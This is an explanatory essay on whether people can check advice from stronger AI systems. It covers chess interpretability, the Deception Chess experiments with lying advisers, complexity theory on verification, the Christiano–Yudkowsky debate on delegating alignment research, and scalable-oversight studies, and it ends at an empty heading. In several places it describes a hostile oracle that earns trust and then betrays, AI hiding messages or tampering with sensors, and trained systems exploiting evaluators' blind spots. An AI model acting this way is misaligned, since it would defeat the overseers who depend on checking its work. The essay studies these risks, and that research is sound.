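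The match between human concepts and a network's activations may weaken in the later layers, close to where the network selects its move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program, which plays at about grandmaster level without search. They took positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as an outpost for a knight, and tried to detect each concept from the activations in different layers. Their detectors were right up to about 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would score 50% in a balanced yes-or-no test.

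The detectors also did worse on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 84% on ordinary positions to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its representations become more alien as its play improves. The experiment does not establish the second claim, because it compared layers of one network instead of stronger and weaker networks. The later layers may also discard information they no longer need for choosing a move, or store it in a form these detectors can't read.

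An explanation in familiar terms, such as "the queen supports the centre", may be true of a position but have had little to do with the program's choice. It can still help a player check the move, because a reason that a person can confirm on the board supports the move whether or not the network used it, just as a student's proof can be valid even if it differs from the teacher's. Checking is harder when no short reason in human terms is strong enough to show that the move is good.

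### Choosing moves that a weaker player can follow

Players often take a move from an engine and then find that they can't follow it up. In that case, it might be better to change the engine than to keep training the player. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes engines meant to avoid this problem. In the paper, a strong engine's move counts as interpretable if a weaker player who takes over afterwards can find an effective way to continue.

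They tested the engines in two forms of team chess. In the first, each side has a strong and a weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. Partners cannot consult each other. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move with it. The weak partner was Maia, the program that imitates human play. This version was trained on games by players stronger than only about a fifth of those on a large chess website. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with a small version of Leela.

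The best engine in the coin-toss game looked two half-moves ahead, considered every way the coin could fall, and used information about Maia to choose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's. In ordinary chess, where it had to play every move itself, it scored only 14% against Leela. In hand and brain, the best engine searched using Maia's own predictions and scored 60%, but it scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Playing weakly did not help by itself, since Maia scored just 40% in hand and brain when it chose its moves without a stronger partner.

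Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the team's chances of winning. In the coin-toss games, the best engine's moves lowered them by 1.37 percentage points on average, and Leela's by 1.16. But the moves of Maia, the weaker partner, lowered them by 3.37 points when it played with that engine and 4.21 when it played with Leela. The team therefore gained more from Maia's better moves than it lost from the engine's worse ones. Developers can face a similar tradeoff when they train language models to write answers that people can check.

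These scores overstate how much the engines helped their own partners, because part of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. In hand and brain, the most successful engine made its own partner's moves slightly worse and gained by provoking errors from its opponents. A weak player may also play the next few moves well without being able to tell whether the strong partner's move was the best available, or even sound.

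The engines also relied on a model of how their partner played. One engine used a general model of players at the right level and was paired with imitations of 23 individual players. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of them. Engines trained with Maia lost when they were paired with a weakened version of Stockfish, even though it was about as strong as Maia.

Hamade and colleagues left tests with human partners to later work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people played hand and brain, but with a Maia partner rated 1500, far below superhuman strength. Maia is an imperfect substitute for a person. Shoresh reports that it matches human moves just over half the time and, like people, tends to favor captures and checks. People also tend to prefer advancing to retreating, but Maia moved backwards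 no less often than Leela. It may therefore be a poor guide to how people would cope with a move like AlphaZero's queen retreat.

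## Can a player tell sound advice from deliberately bad advice?

AlphaZero's moves are hard to check, but they are at least meant to win. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which the player can't assume this about the advice they get. The advice comes from an "oracle", the paper's term for a chess program that can only send messages. A random draw before the game decides whether the oracle's advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds of the draw but not the result.

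Both kinds of oracle play far better than the player and the opponent. The chance that the oracle is friendly is low enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it, so the player can gain only by telling some good advice from bad. The experimenters could test whether the advice makes a difference by having the player choose a move before hearing from the oracle, then keep that move or switch to a suggested one. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how likely the oracle has to be friendly before a player should listen. They would find a threshold of 40% more worrying for human safety than one of 20%. Their paper is a proposal and reports no games.

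They also explain when a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. For example, a player might open two of many doors, one after the other, and hear a suggestion before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle names the great prize first. A hostile oracle wouldn't, because the player would gain more from the great prize than they would lose from a bad second suggestion. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next suggestion. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of oracle behave differently enough for the player to tell them apart.

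Suppose the game also has a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second. The great prize is worth 10, and the trap subtracts 100. A hostile oracle can name the prize, earn the player's trust and then name the trap, which leaves the player at −90. Because a hostile oracle will copy whatever a friendly one does first, the player can no longer learn anything about the oracle's aims from finding the prize.

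Chess is more like the game with the trap, since one blunder can outweigh thirty good moves. But if a hostile adviser gives good advice for too long, the player may reach a position they can win alone. A hostile adviser could also say anything a friendly one says, so according to Miller and colleagues, a friendly adviser may have to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong to the player. It might then never suggest a strong move that looks weak, such as AlphaZero's queen retreat.

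### One honest adviser and two liars

In 2023 volunteers tried something similar with people as the advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had proposed on Facebook a test of whether people play better chess with advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. The test was meant to indicate whether people could use AI systems to work out how to make AI safe when they can't trust the answers. In *Lying to chess players for alignment*, Zane (2023) turned the suggestion into a design and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

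In Zane's design, player A takes advice from three stronger players and faces an opponent, B, who is better than A but worse than the advisers. One adviser, chosen at random, is honest, and the other two lie. If A wins, the advice probably helped despite the lies. One reader suggested also trying opponents weaker than A, because a loss to one of them would be stronger evidence that the lies did harm.

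Zane banned chess engines because he wanted advisers to explain their own reasoning. He also banned test games, in which two advisers who disagree play out the position while A watches. He argued that people can't go to a distant galaxy to try out a plan for controlling AI before using it on Earth. Another reader doubted that anyone could enforce the ban on test games, since advisers who keep answering each other's moves are already playing out the game.

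If all three advisers recommend a move, A knows that the honest one is among them, so the move is as reliable as the honest adviser's judgment. If only two recommend it, they may both be lying.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Alex, the advised player, played White against Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Zane advised honestly, and two users called Aphyer and Adam gave deliberately bad advice. Zane put Alex's rating at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US scale, Komodo's at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' at up to 1600. Alex won, although the standard formula gives a player an expected score of 5% to 15% against Komodo at those ratings.

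On move 17, Adam suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be White's first big mistake. Zane did not object, because he had missed Black's best reply. On move 21, Zane wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, so he argued against it. He made up a danger that Black would trap the queen there and accused Zane of plotting to help Black. Alex moved the queen to d3 instead. An engine check later showed that Black really could have trapped the queen on d5, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

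An honest adviser who makes mistakes is hard to tell from a careful liar. Suppose an honest adviser gives two bad recommendations in 20 by accident, and an equally strong liar also gives two by accident but adds a third on purpose. Alex would have to tell two bad moves from three when he could recognise only some of them.

On move 30, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to f7, where Black could capture it. He thought the resulting exchanges would leave White with a simpler, winning endgame. The others were suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex made a queen move that also won. But the pawn push would have given check and left Black only four legal replies, two of which would have let the pawn capture Black's queen. Alex could have worked through these replies himself, although he would still have had to judge the endgame.

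Zane later wondered whether he should have avoided suggesting moves that looked suspicious, the difficulty Miller and colleagues had predicted for a friendly oracle. Distrusting odd moves may be a mistake. Suppose an honest adviser's suggestions look odd to the player 30% of the time, while liars choose natural-looking moves that seem odd only 10% of the time. If each adviser starts with a one in three chance of being the honest one, an odd suggestion raises that adviser's chance to 60%. But the player can't rely on this for long, because liars who notice the player trusting odd moves can start recommending bad moves that look odd.

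After the game, Alex was 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser, up from one in three at the start. He must therefore have thought the evidence was almost five times as likely if Aphyer was honest as if Aphyer was not. Alex had focused on judging moves instead of testing the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser recommended, avoided positions that seemed risky and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. He said that comparing suggestions was much easier than finding a good move himself.

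That approach worked partly because Komodo played badly. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but Komodo gave away material early and collapsed after move 25. Aphyer thought he would quite likely have succeeded if the game had lasted another 15 moves. He waited too long to betray Alex, and a hostile oracle can make the same mistake. It isn't clear how Alex would have fared against an adviser who timed the betrayal better.

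### A beginner with much stronger advisers

In the second game, Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played Black against Komodo 10, a weaker version of the program. Conor Bekaert was the honest adviser, Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the liars, and all three were rated about 1900 on Chess.com.

On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars and moved a knight. Five moves later, the knight could capture a rook on a1. Blake told Max to take it, while Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about running out of time and took the rook immediately. White's queen then captured Max's undefended queen, and White gave checkmate on move 34.

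Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he picked Henri as the second with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he ended up suspecting the right people, whereas Alex had won while trusting a liar. It isn't clear when Max became sure, and the blunder may have convinced him.

Zane thought the liars had a much greater advantage in this game because the gap in skill was wider. The advisers could barely discuss lines beyond one or two moves with Max, so they argued from general strategic ideas. Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions this way than the liars did.

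Suppose a bad move fails because of a reply that comes five moves later. If the player can follow five moves, the honest adviser can show that reply, and the liar can't answer it if the refutation is correct. If the player can follow only two, the honest adviser can say only that something bad will happen later, and the liar can say the same about the honest adviser's move. Both then have to argue from general principles, so the honest adviser may say that it is safer to exchange pieces, and the liar that it is better to keep attacking. Each principle is often right, and which one applies here depends on the lines that the player can't follow.

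This explanation is plausible, but Max's decisive mistake is a poor example of it. Conor needed to show him only one move, White's capture of the queen, which even a beginner can understand. Zane himself thought lack of time was the main cause of Max's problems, although the game took only a little over two of the three hours available. The skill gap was also not the only difference between this game and the first. Two games prove little, since they would produce one win and one loss half the time even if both players had an even chance of winning.

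Max's trouble with chess notation makes the result even harder to interpret. His second move may have come from a misunderstanding with his advisers, and on move 15 he advanced the wrong pawn. Zane called the confusion and the short time limit confounders that obscured the effect of the lies. A reader replied that they belong in the test. People who get research advice from AI systems will also make basic mistakes and run short of time, and good advisers should anticipate this. The honest adviser could have asked for a few minutes to explain the notation. If he didn't ask because he feared Max wouldn't trust him, that would also be useful to know.

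Another reader objected that a player who keeps confusing the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Conor and Zane did explain some of the notation during the opening. Zane added that people working on AI safety may not know which actions will succeed, but that they know what they are trying to achieve.

Before the first game, a volunteer had suggested a control in which the player has three honest advisers against the same opponent. Several games with each set of advisers would largely settle why Max lost. If he also lost most of the games with honest advisers, confusion or lack of skill would be enough to explain his loss. If he won most of them, the lies would be the more likely cause.

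### Written arguments about a single move

Another volunteer had predicted that stronger players would be much harder to deceive if the skill gap between player and adviser stayed the same. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) wrote arguments between two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive. He asked LessWrong readers, including some stronger players, to choose a move without an engine or a time limit. They did not have to play out the game.

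In the first position, the honest adviser recommended moving Black's queen to c5, and the deceptive one recommended exchanging queens. A player rated 2100 on the US scale and another rated 1900 on Chess.com both chose the exchange. A third player, who estimated their own rating at about 1450, initially agreed with the honest adviser's move. But that adviser had defended it with a line of 18 half-moves, which the player couldn't follow and came to see as deceptive, so they switched to the exchange.

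These answers are weak evidence that strong players are easy to fool. Willis conceded that the two moves were close in strength and that Black was better after either. The 2100-rated player, who was stronger than Willis, thought the queen move was probably fine too. Another reader picked the queen move mainly because the exchange looked more natural, and guessed that Willis had used a computer to find the better move. That reader got the right answer for a reason largely unrelated to the debate.

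The choice of move mattered much more in the second position. According to an engine, the honest adviser's move, h3, gave White an advantage of about two pawns, while the deceptive adviser's move, h4, left White two pawns worse off. Readers could question both advisers, and Willis wrote the replies. The reader with a rating of about 1450 questioned the advisers at length, decided with 75% confidence that the deceptive one was honest, and chose h4.

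The deceptive adviser had defended h4 with a combination that won material for White. The reader could see the material gain, but not that Black's position was better anyway. The honest adviser, answering a question about a different move, had warned that the same combination would win material but leave Black slightly better, but the reader never followed this up. The reader then consulted Stockfish and still couldn't see why Black was winning, even after 12 half-moves. This case fits Zane's explanation better than Max's blunder does, because the reader could check the part of the line that supported the bad move but not the part that refuted it.

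The reader thought that asking the honest adviser at least two more questions might have exposed the mistake. Formal methods of AI debate let advisers respond to each other, but Willis's rules did not, which made the mistake harder to expose. Willis also wrote for both advisers, so when the reader tried to trick them by pretending to reject both moves, Willis recognized the bluff and neither adviser fell for it.

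Zane also planned to test players on single positions. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, he asked for positions with one clearly best move that the advisers could almost always find and the player could not. He wanted mostly quiet positional moves, because tactical solutions are often easy to verify. But in *Deception chess*, a recruitment thread on Chess.com, LordWilmgaddark wrote that few people skilled enough to advise had signed up, and later that the organiser had cancelled the experiment. Zane wrote afterwards that he had organised only two games.

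A much larger experiment studied a related skill, spotting players who secretly use an engine. According to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, more than 4,000 people judged whether one of the players was cheating in seven complete games. They were right about 54% of the time, even though they could see an engine's evaluation after every move and analyse the games with other engines. But people who can't tell when a strong move came from a computer may still recognise a bad move.

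## Is checking easier than producing once the task is not a game?

People often assume that an answer is easier to check than to find. The usual example is a sudoku, a 9-by-9 grid in which each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 9. A person can check a completed grid in a few minutes by reading 27 groups of nine digits, but solving the puzzle can take an evening. If 51 squares are empty, there are 9^51 (about 4.6 × 10^48) ways to fill them, though a good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them.

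The gap widens on larger grids. A sudoku of 25 by 25 squares has 75 groups of 25, so the checker reads 1,875 numbers instead of 243. As the grids grow, no known method of solving them stays nearly as fast as checking.

Computer scientists describe this kind of problem with the class NP. Lecture slides from Stanford define a verifier V as a program that always stops and for which

x is true ↔ there is a certificate c such that V accepts (x, c).

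Here x might be the claim that a certain sudoku has a solution, and c the completed grid. Claims of this kind belong to NP if the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve this fast without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

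A failed check doesn't show that the claim is false. If V rejects a certificate c, either x is false, or x is true and someone supplied the wrong c. For example, a sudoku that someone filled in incorrectly may still have a solution.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks people conclude too much from this theory. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, finding a solution is harder than checking one for some of these problems. That leaves open how many of the problems people care about have solutions that are easy to check.

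### Claims with no known short certificate

A person can show that a sudoku has a second solution by writing it down, but showing that it has no second solution requires ruling out every other way of completing the grid, and no known method gives a short proof of that in every case. Claims that something has no flaws have the same form. Someone can show that a program has a security hole by pointing to it, but to show that the program has none, they must account for every input an attacker might try. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives another example, confirming that a plan contains no hidden message.

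"This move wins" is more complicated again. Written out in full, it means:

there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, … White wins.

A list of White's answers to every sequence of Black replies soon becomes too long to manage, as the earlier count of chess lines showed, and nobody knows of a short certificate that works in general.

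Claims like this are typical of a larger class, PSPACE. It contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. If a game has to end within a modest number of moves, a computer can work out who wins by following one line of play at a time. It stores only that line and the best result so far at each step, then reuses the memory for the next line, though the whole search may take longer than the age of the universe. All of NP lies inside PSPACE, because a computer can also try certificates one at a time. Most experts believe PSPACE is larger than NP, though again there is no proof.

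These classes describe how difficulty grows, so they don't apply directly to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board size. Theorists instead study generalised chess, played on an n by n board with more pieces. Without a rule to cut long games short, the length of a game can grow exponentially with the size of the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a computer can find the winner in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be turned into a question about a chess position.

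So no method can be fast on all positions. This is proven, whereas the difficulty of large sudokus depends on the unproven belief that P and NP differ. If every win in generalised chess had a short certificate, NP would equal EXPTIME, which few experts expect.

Outside games, a plan has this form whenever its success depends on how other people respond. A company that cuts its prices needs a response to each move its competitors might make, and to each move they might make after that. The commenter who mentioned hidden messages suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to PSPACE than to NP.

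### Programs that are easier to write than to check

Wentworth's own example is harder still. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine for every program and input whether the program will halt (Wikipedia, *Halting problem*).

To prove this, suppose a program H always answered this question correctly. Someone could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

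Even for a very short program, it can be hard to tell whether it will ever halt. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742.

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. The newsletter Computer Things notes that this rules out a perfect bug finder and a perfect test of whether a new version of a program behaves like the old one. These limits apply to methods that have to work for all programs, and people can still settle many particular cases.

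Rice's theorem doesn't show that checking is harder than producing either. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of the theorem for both finding true statements about a program and checking statements that someone else has proposed. They found that discovering the statements is harder, although no method can do either task perfectly.

Wentworth's comparison is also uneven, as several commenters objected, because the writer can choose any program that halts, while the checker has to handle every program anyone might submit. One commenter suggested a better example, a semiprime (the product of two primes), because one person can produce a semiprime more easily than another can check that same number. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for the factors, and for numbers hundreds of digits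 long this may be hopeless.

The difficulty disappears if the writer also gives the factors, 89 and 97. Another commenter pointed out that verifying, in complexity theory, means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and that Wentworth's writer supplied no proof that the program halts. A person who asks an AI system for advice can likewise ask for evidence that makes the advice easy to check. But the writer of the semiprime had the factors from the start, whereas a chess engine that has found a move by searching millions of positions and estimating their value may have no short proof to give.

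### Sending back what one can't check

A checker can reject an answer that is hard to judge and ask for an easier one. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter imagined asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one.

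This policy rejects good answers that have no simple substitute. A player who refused every move they couldn't understand would never play AlphaZero's queen retreat. But for a lot of ordinary work, a clear answer that is nearly as good will do.

A worse problem is that the checker has to notice that an answer is unclear. A program may seem certain to run forever but stop because of a trick on one line. If the adviser is trying to get a bad answer accepted, it will look for answers with flaws that the checker wouldn't think to check for, and the checker won't send those answers back.

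The commenter who had proposed the policy conceded that an adversarial trick could fool someone this way, but expected that others could usually point the trick out. A defender may have to search a whole program to find a security hole, but only has to look at one place to confirm a hole that someone else has found. If the defender still has doubts, the finder can demonstrate a working attack. The commenter had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

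The commenter replied that this kind of evidence is biased, because if some flaws are too subtle for people to recognise even when someone points them out, people won't collect examples of them. The commenter suggested looking instead for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. That seems a good test, because it doesn't require an example that nobody can understand. If stronger AI systems produced flaws that took longer to confirm, people could see the trend before they lost the ability to confirm such flaws at all.

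Confirming flaws one by one doesn't show that none are left. Another commenter described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system checks again. When it stops reporting problems, the program may be sound, or the system may have missed a problem or withheld one.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single missed error would do. One side of the discussion argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. They said almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if the penalty for missing an error were death. The other side replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either.

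### Handing alignment research to AI

The argument matters in practice because some researchers hope to hand AI systems much of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. For instance, an AI system might propose a training method meant to keep its successors honest, and people would have to decide whether to use it.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research group MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in its *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people couldn't check the proposals that matter most. A system smarter than people considers options that they don't, so they can't foresee what it will propose. Its output acts on a world that they only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting the output whether the results will be good. He thinks people could trace all of a plan's effects in advance only if the system that made it were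 much weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and easy enough for people to check that they could use it safely.

This is too strong as a general claim about answers. A computer can be far better than a person at solving sudokus, and the person can still check every square of its solutions. The argument works better for plans that depend on unfamiliar facts about the world. In Yudkowsky's example, people in the thirteenth century could not have told from the design of an air conditioner why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics. Switching it on would have shown them that it cools a room, but not whether the chemicals inside it were safe.

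Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded to Yudkowsky's list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify such contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and wrote that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no examples there and said his list was mostly stated without argument, but examples are easy to find. Engineers who couldn't design a new computer chip can run programs on it, and physicists who would never have thought of general relativity can test its predictions.

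Christiano also expects AI systems to be useful for alignment before they are catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. Developers could search for AI systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. But he writes in the same post that an AI system might tamper with sensors in ways that people couldn't recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions may have no recognisable consequences for many years.

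Two years later, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) attributed the disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano to their views on how hard it is to verify solutions. In Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks verification is generally easy in some sense, so delegating alignment research to AI makes sense, whereas Wentworth thinks it is usually hard. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and was worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects alignment research done by AI to have similarly unnoticed flaws. Even so, he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most of this work to AI.

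Several readers replied that he had misdescribed Christiano. One said Christiano claims only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Another said Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy, since he considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Christiano's list of things people couldn't recognise supports these readers.

The two claims matter for different decisions. Suppose a safety method takes 100,000 hours to develop and 10,000 hours to check. A team that has time for the check saves 90,000 hours by delegating the development. But a team with only 1,000 hours can't finish the check, even though checking is ten times easier than developing the method. If one missed flaw could be catastrophic, this team isn't justified in using the method.

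Wentworth's examples of household goods show that buyers miss flaws, but not that finding the flaws is harder than building a better refrigerator. Most people are still better off buying a refrigerator than making their own. It is also unclear how common the flaws are. One reader reported that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features they hadn't noticed, and Wentworth's prediction would take substantial resources to test.

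Another example from the discussion of Wentworth's post is harder to answer. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part is right. One of them makes a yellow connector. The product fails, and nobody can tell whether the connector was to blame. Suppose each part independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The product then fails about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that the connector is wrong from 1% to only about 1.6%. People may therefore learn almost nothing about one contribution to a large project, even from a clear result.

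In the same discussion, one commenter argued that most real problems lie outside NP, using the example of which refrigerator would be best for someone according to their own long-term values. Another replied that the refrigerator question isn't yet a problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody can describe a computation that would answer it, even with unlimited time. People know exactly what they would compute for chess if they could, but for the refrigerator they would first have to work out what counts as a right answer.

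Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recently told Transformer (*No, alignment isn't solved*) that basic methods of scalable oversight, which help weaker evaluators judge more capable systems, had worked better than he expected. He also said that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. His impression somewhat supports Christiano's side, but the systems in dispute may be much harder to oversee than those studied so far.

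### Training an AI system against its checker

Developers also rely on checks to train AI systems, because they reward the answers that pass. In a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky agreed that people who can verify solutions to a problem can train a system to produce them. If they can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, he expects training to produce a system that exploits the flaws in their judgment. He imagined a foundation whose judges give essay prizes to people who reassure them that AI is even less risky than they think. A system trained on those verdicts wouldn't learn to tell the foundation it is wrong.

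Even fairly good judges can accept mostly bad arguments if good ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and the judges accept 80% of the sound ones and 2% of the others. They would accept 8 sound arguments and about 20 unsound ones. A system trained to imitate the accepted arguments would learn largely from the judges' mistakes.

The post's author replied that AI systems would do most of their learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, then get a little training with scalable oversight. A commenter objected that this relies on good performance on those tasks carrying over to one that people can't check, judging whether the next AI system is safe.

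The AI researcher Jason Wei expects AI to progress fastest on tasks that are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", which he calls verifier's law. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at the same time, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by how good they are instead of only passing or failing them.

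Checking can be easier than producing, about as hard, or harder, and Wei gives an example of each. Anyone can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers years. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. A diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

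The law is plausible but not established. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He also notes that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions and that benchmarks that don't would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that don't meet them. The website example covers only part of the job, because a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether their password is safe.

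Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. If AlphaEvolve finds an arrangement that fits, anyone can check it with a ruler or a short calculation. This shows that a hexagon of that size is big enough, but proving that it is the smallest would require ruling out every possible arrangement in a smaller one.

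AlphaZero could learn from the results of millions of complete games even though its individual moves are hard to check. So verifier's law may help predict where AI systems will become superhuman, but it doesn't show that people will be able to verify what those systems recommend.

### What a game supplies

Five features of chess made AlphaZero's training possible: the rules are fixed, players agree on the result, a computer can simulate a game with little computation, it can repeat the simulation millions of times, and losing does no harm. Other tasks have only some of these features.

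| | Chess move | Piece of software | Drug candidate | Policy proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Mostly, but users and attackers do unexpected things | Biology is stable but only partly understood | No, people and institutions adapt |
| Agreed result | Win, draw or loss | Where people can state what the program should do | Often, though people may weigh benefits and side effects differently | Often disputed |
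| Cheap simulation | Yes | Usually, by running it | Partial, using cells, animals and computer models | Rough models only |
| Many repetitions | Millions of games | Thousands of test runs | Hundreds or thousands of patients | A few, under different conditions |
| Harmless failure | Yes | In an isolated test, but often not after release | No, patients bear the risk | Rarely |

Software comes closest to chess, because a programmer can run it again and again on a computer where mistakes do no damage. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Someone also has to specify exactly what the program should do, and *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that these specifications are complex for many real programs.

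People can check whether a drug works without understanding how, much as they can look up a tablebase move without knowing its purpose. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. Rare harms are harder to detect. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases.

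Testing a policy lacks most of what makes such a trial informative. After a government raises the minimum wage, employers change their plans, the economy changes for other reasons, and nobody can observe the same country without the increase. People may also disagree about how many lost jobs a given rise in pay would justify. Trying the policy in a few regions helps, but it takes about 200 independent trials (a chess engine can play that many games overnight) to distinguish reliably between a kind of measure that works 60% of the time and one that works half the time.

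Alignment research shares some features with software and some with policy. Researchers can test a training method many times on weak AI systems, where failure does little harm, and Christiano expects to learn a lot this way. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that fixes developed on weak systems will almost certainly break in a superintelligence, partly because it would for the first time have a real option of defeating its creators. If he is right, tests on weak systems leave out the situation in which the method most needs to work.

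## How well do people check AI answers outside games?

Researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether someone checked an AI answer correctly. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which places the model between non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who couldn't do the task well alone, answer questions with the model's help, and the experts, who know the answers, grade the results. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), researchers measure success by how close the non-experts come to what experts would achieve with the same model. A method that closes this gap might later help experts check systems more knowledgeable than they are.

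In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People who used the model did better than the model alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that this had helped.

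### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and doubted this explanation. In the version published in 2026, they report that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

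That strategy can beat both partners without anyone detecting an error in an unfamiliar answer. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of every kind of question, the pair's accuracy is

k + (1 − k)m.

This is k(1 − m) more than the model achieves alone. With k = 30% and m = 70%, the pair gets 79% right, a gain of 9 percentage points. With the same k and a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain is 1.5 points. If the model already correctly answers every question the person can answer, there is no gain.

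The message counts don't prove that people did this. People probably wrote more messages about hard questions, which they would have got wrong more often even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also can't explain the results on the stories, because people had no prior knowledge of them. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy on the story questions. Some people may have checked the model's claims about the stories, for example by looking up a passage it mentioned.

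### Two experiments with harder questions

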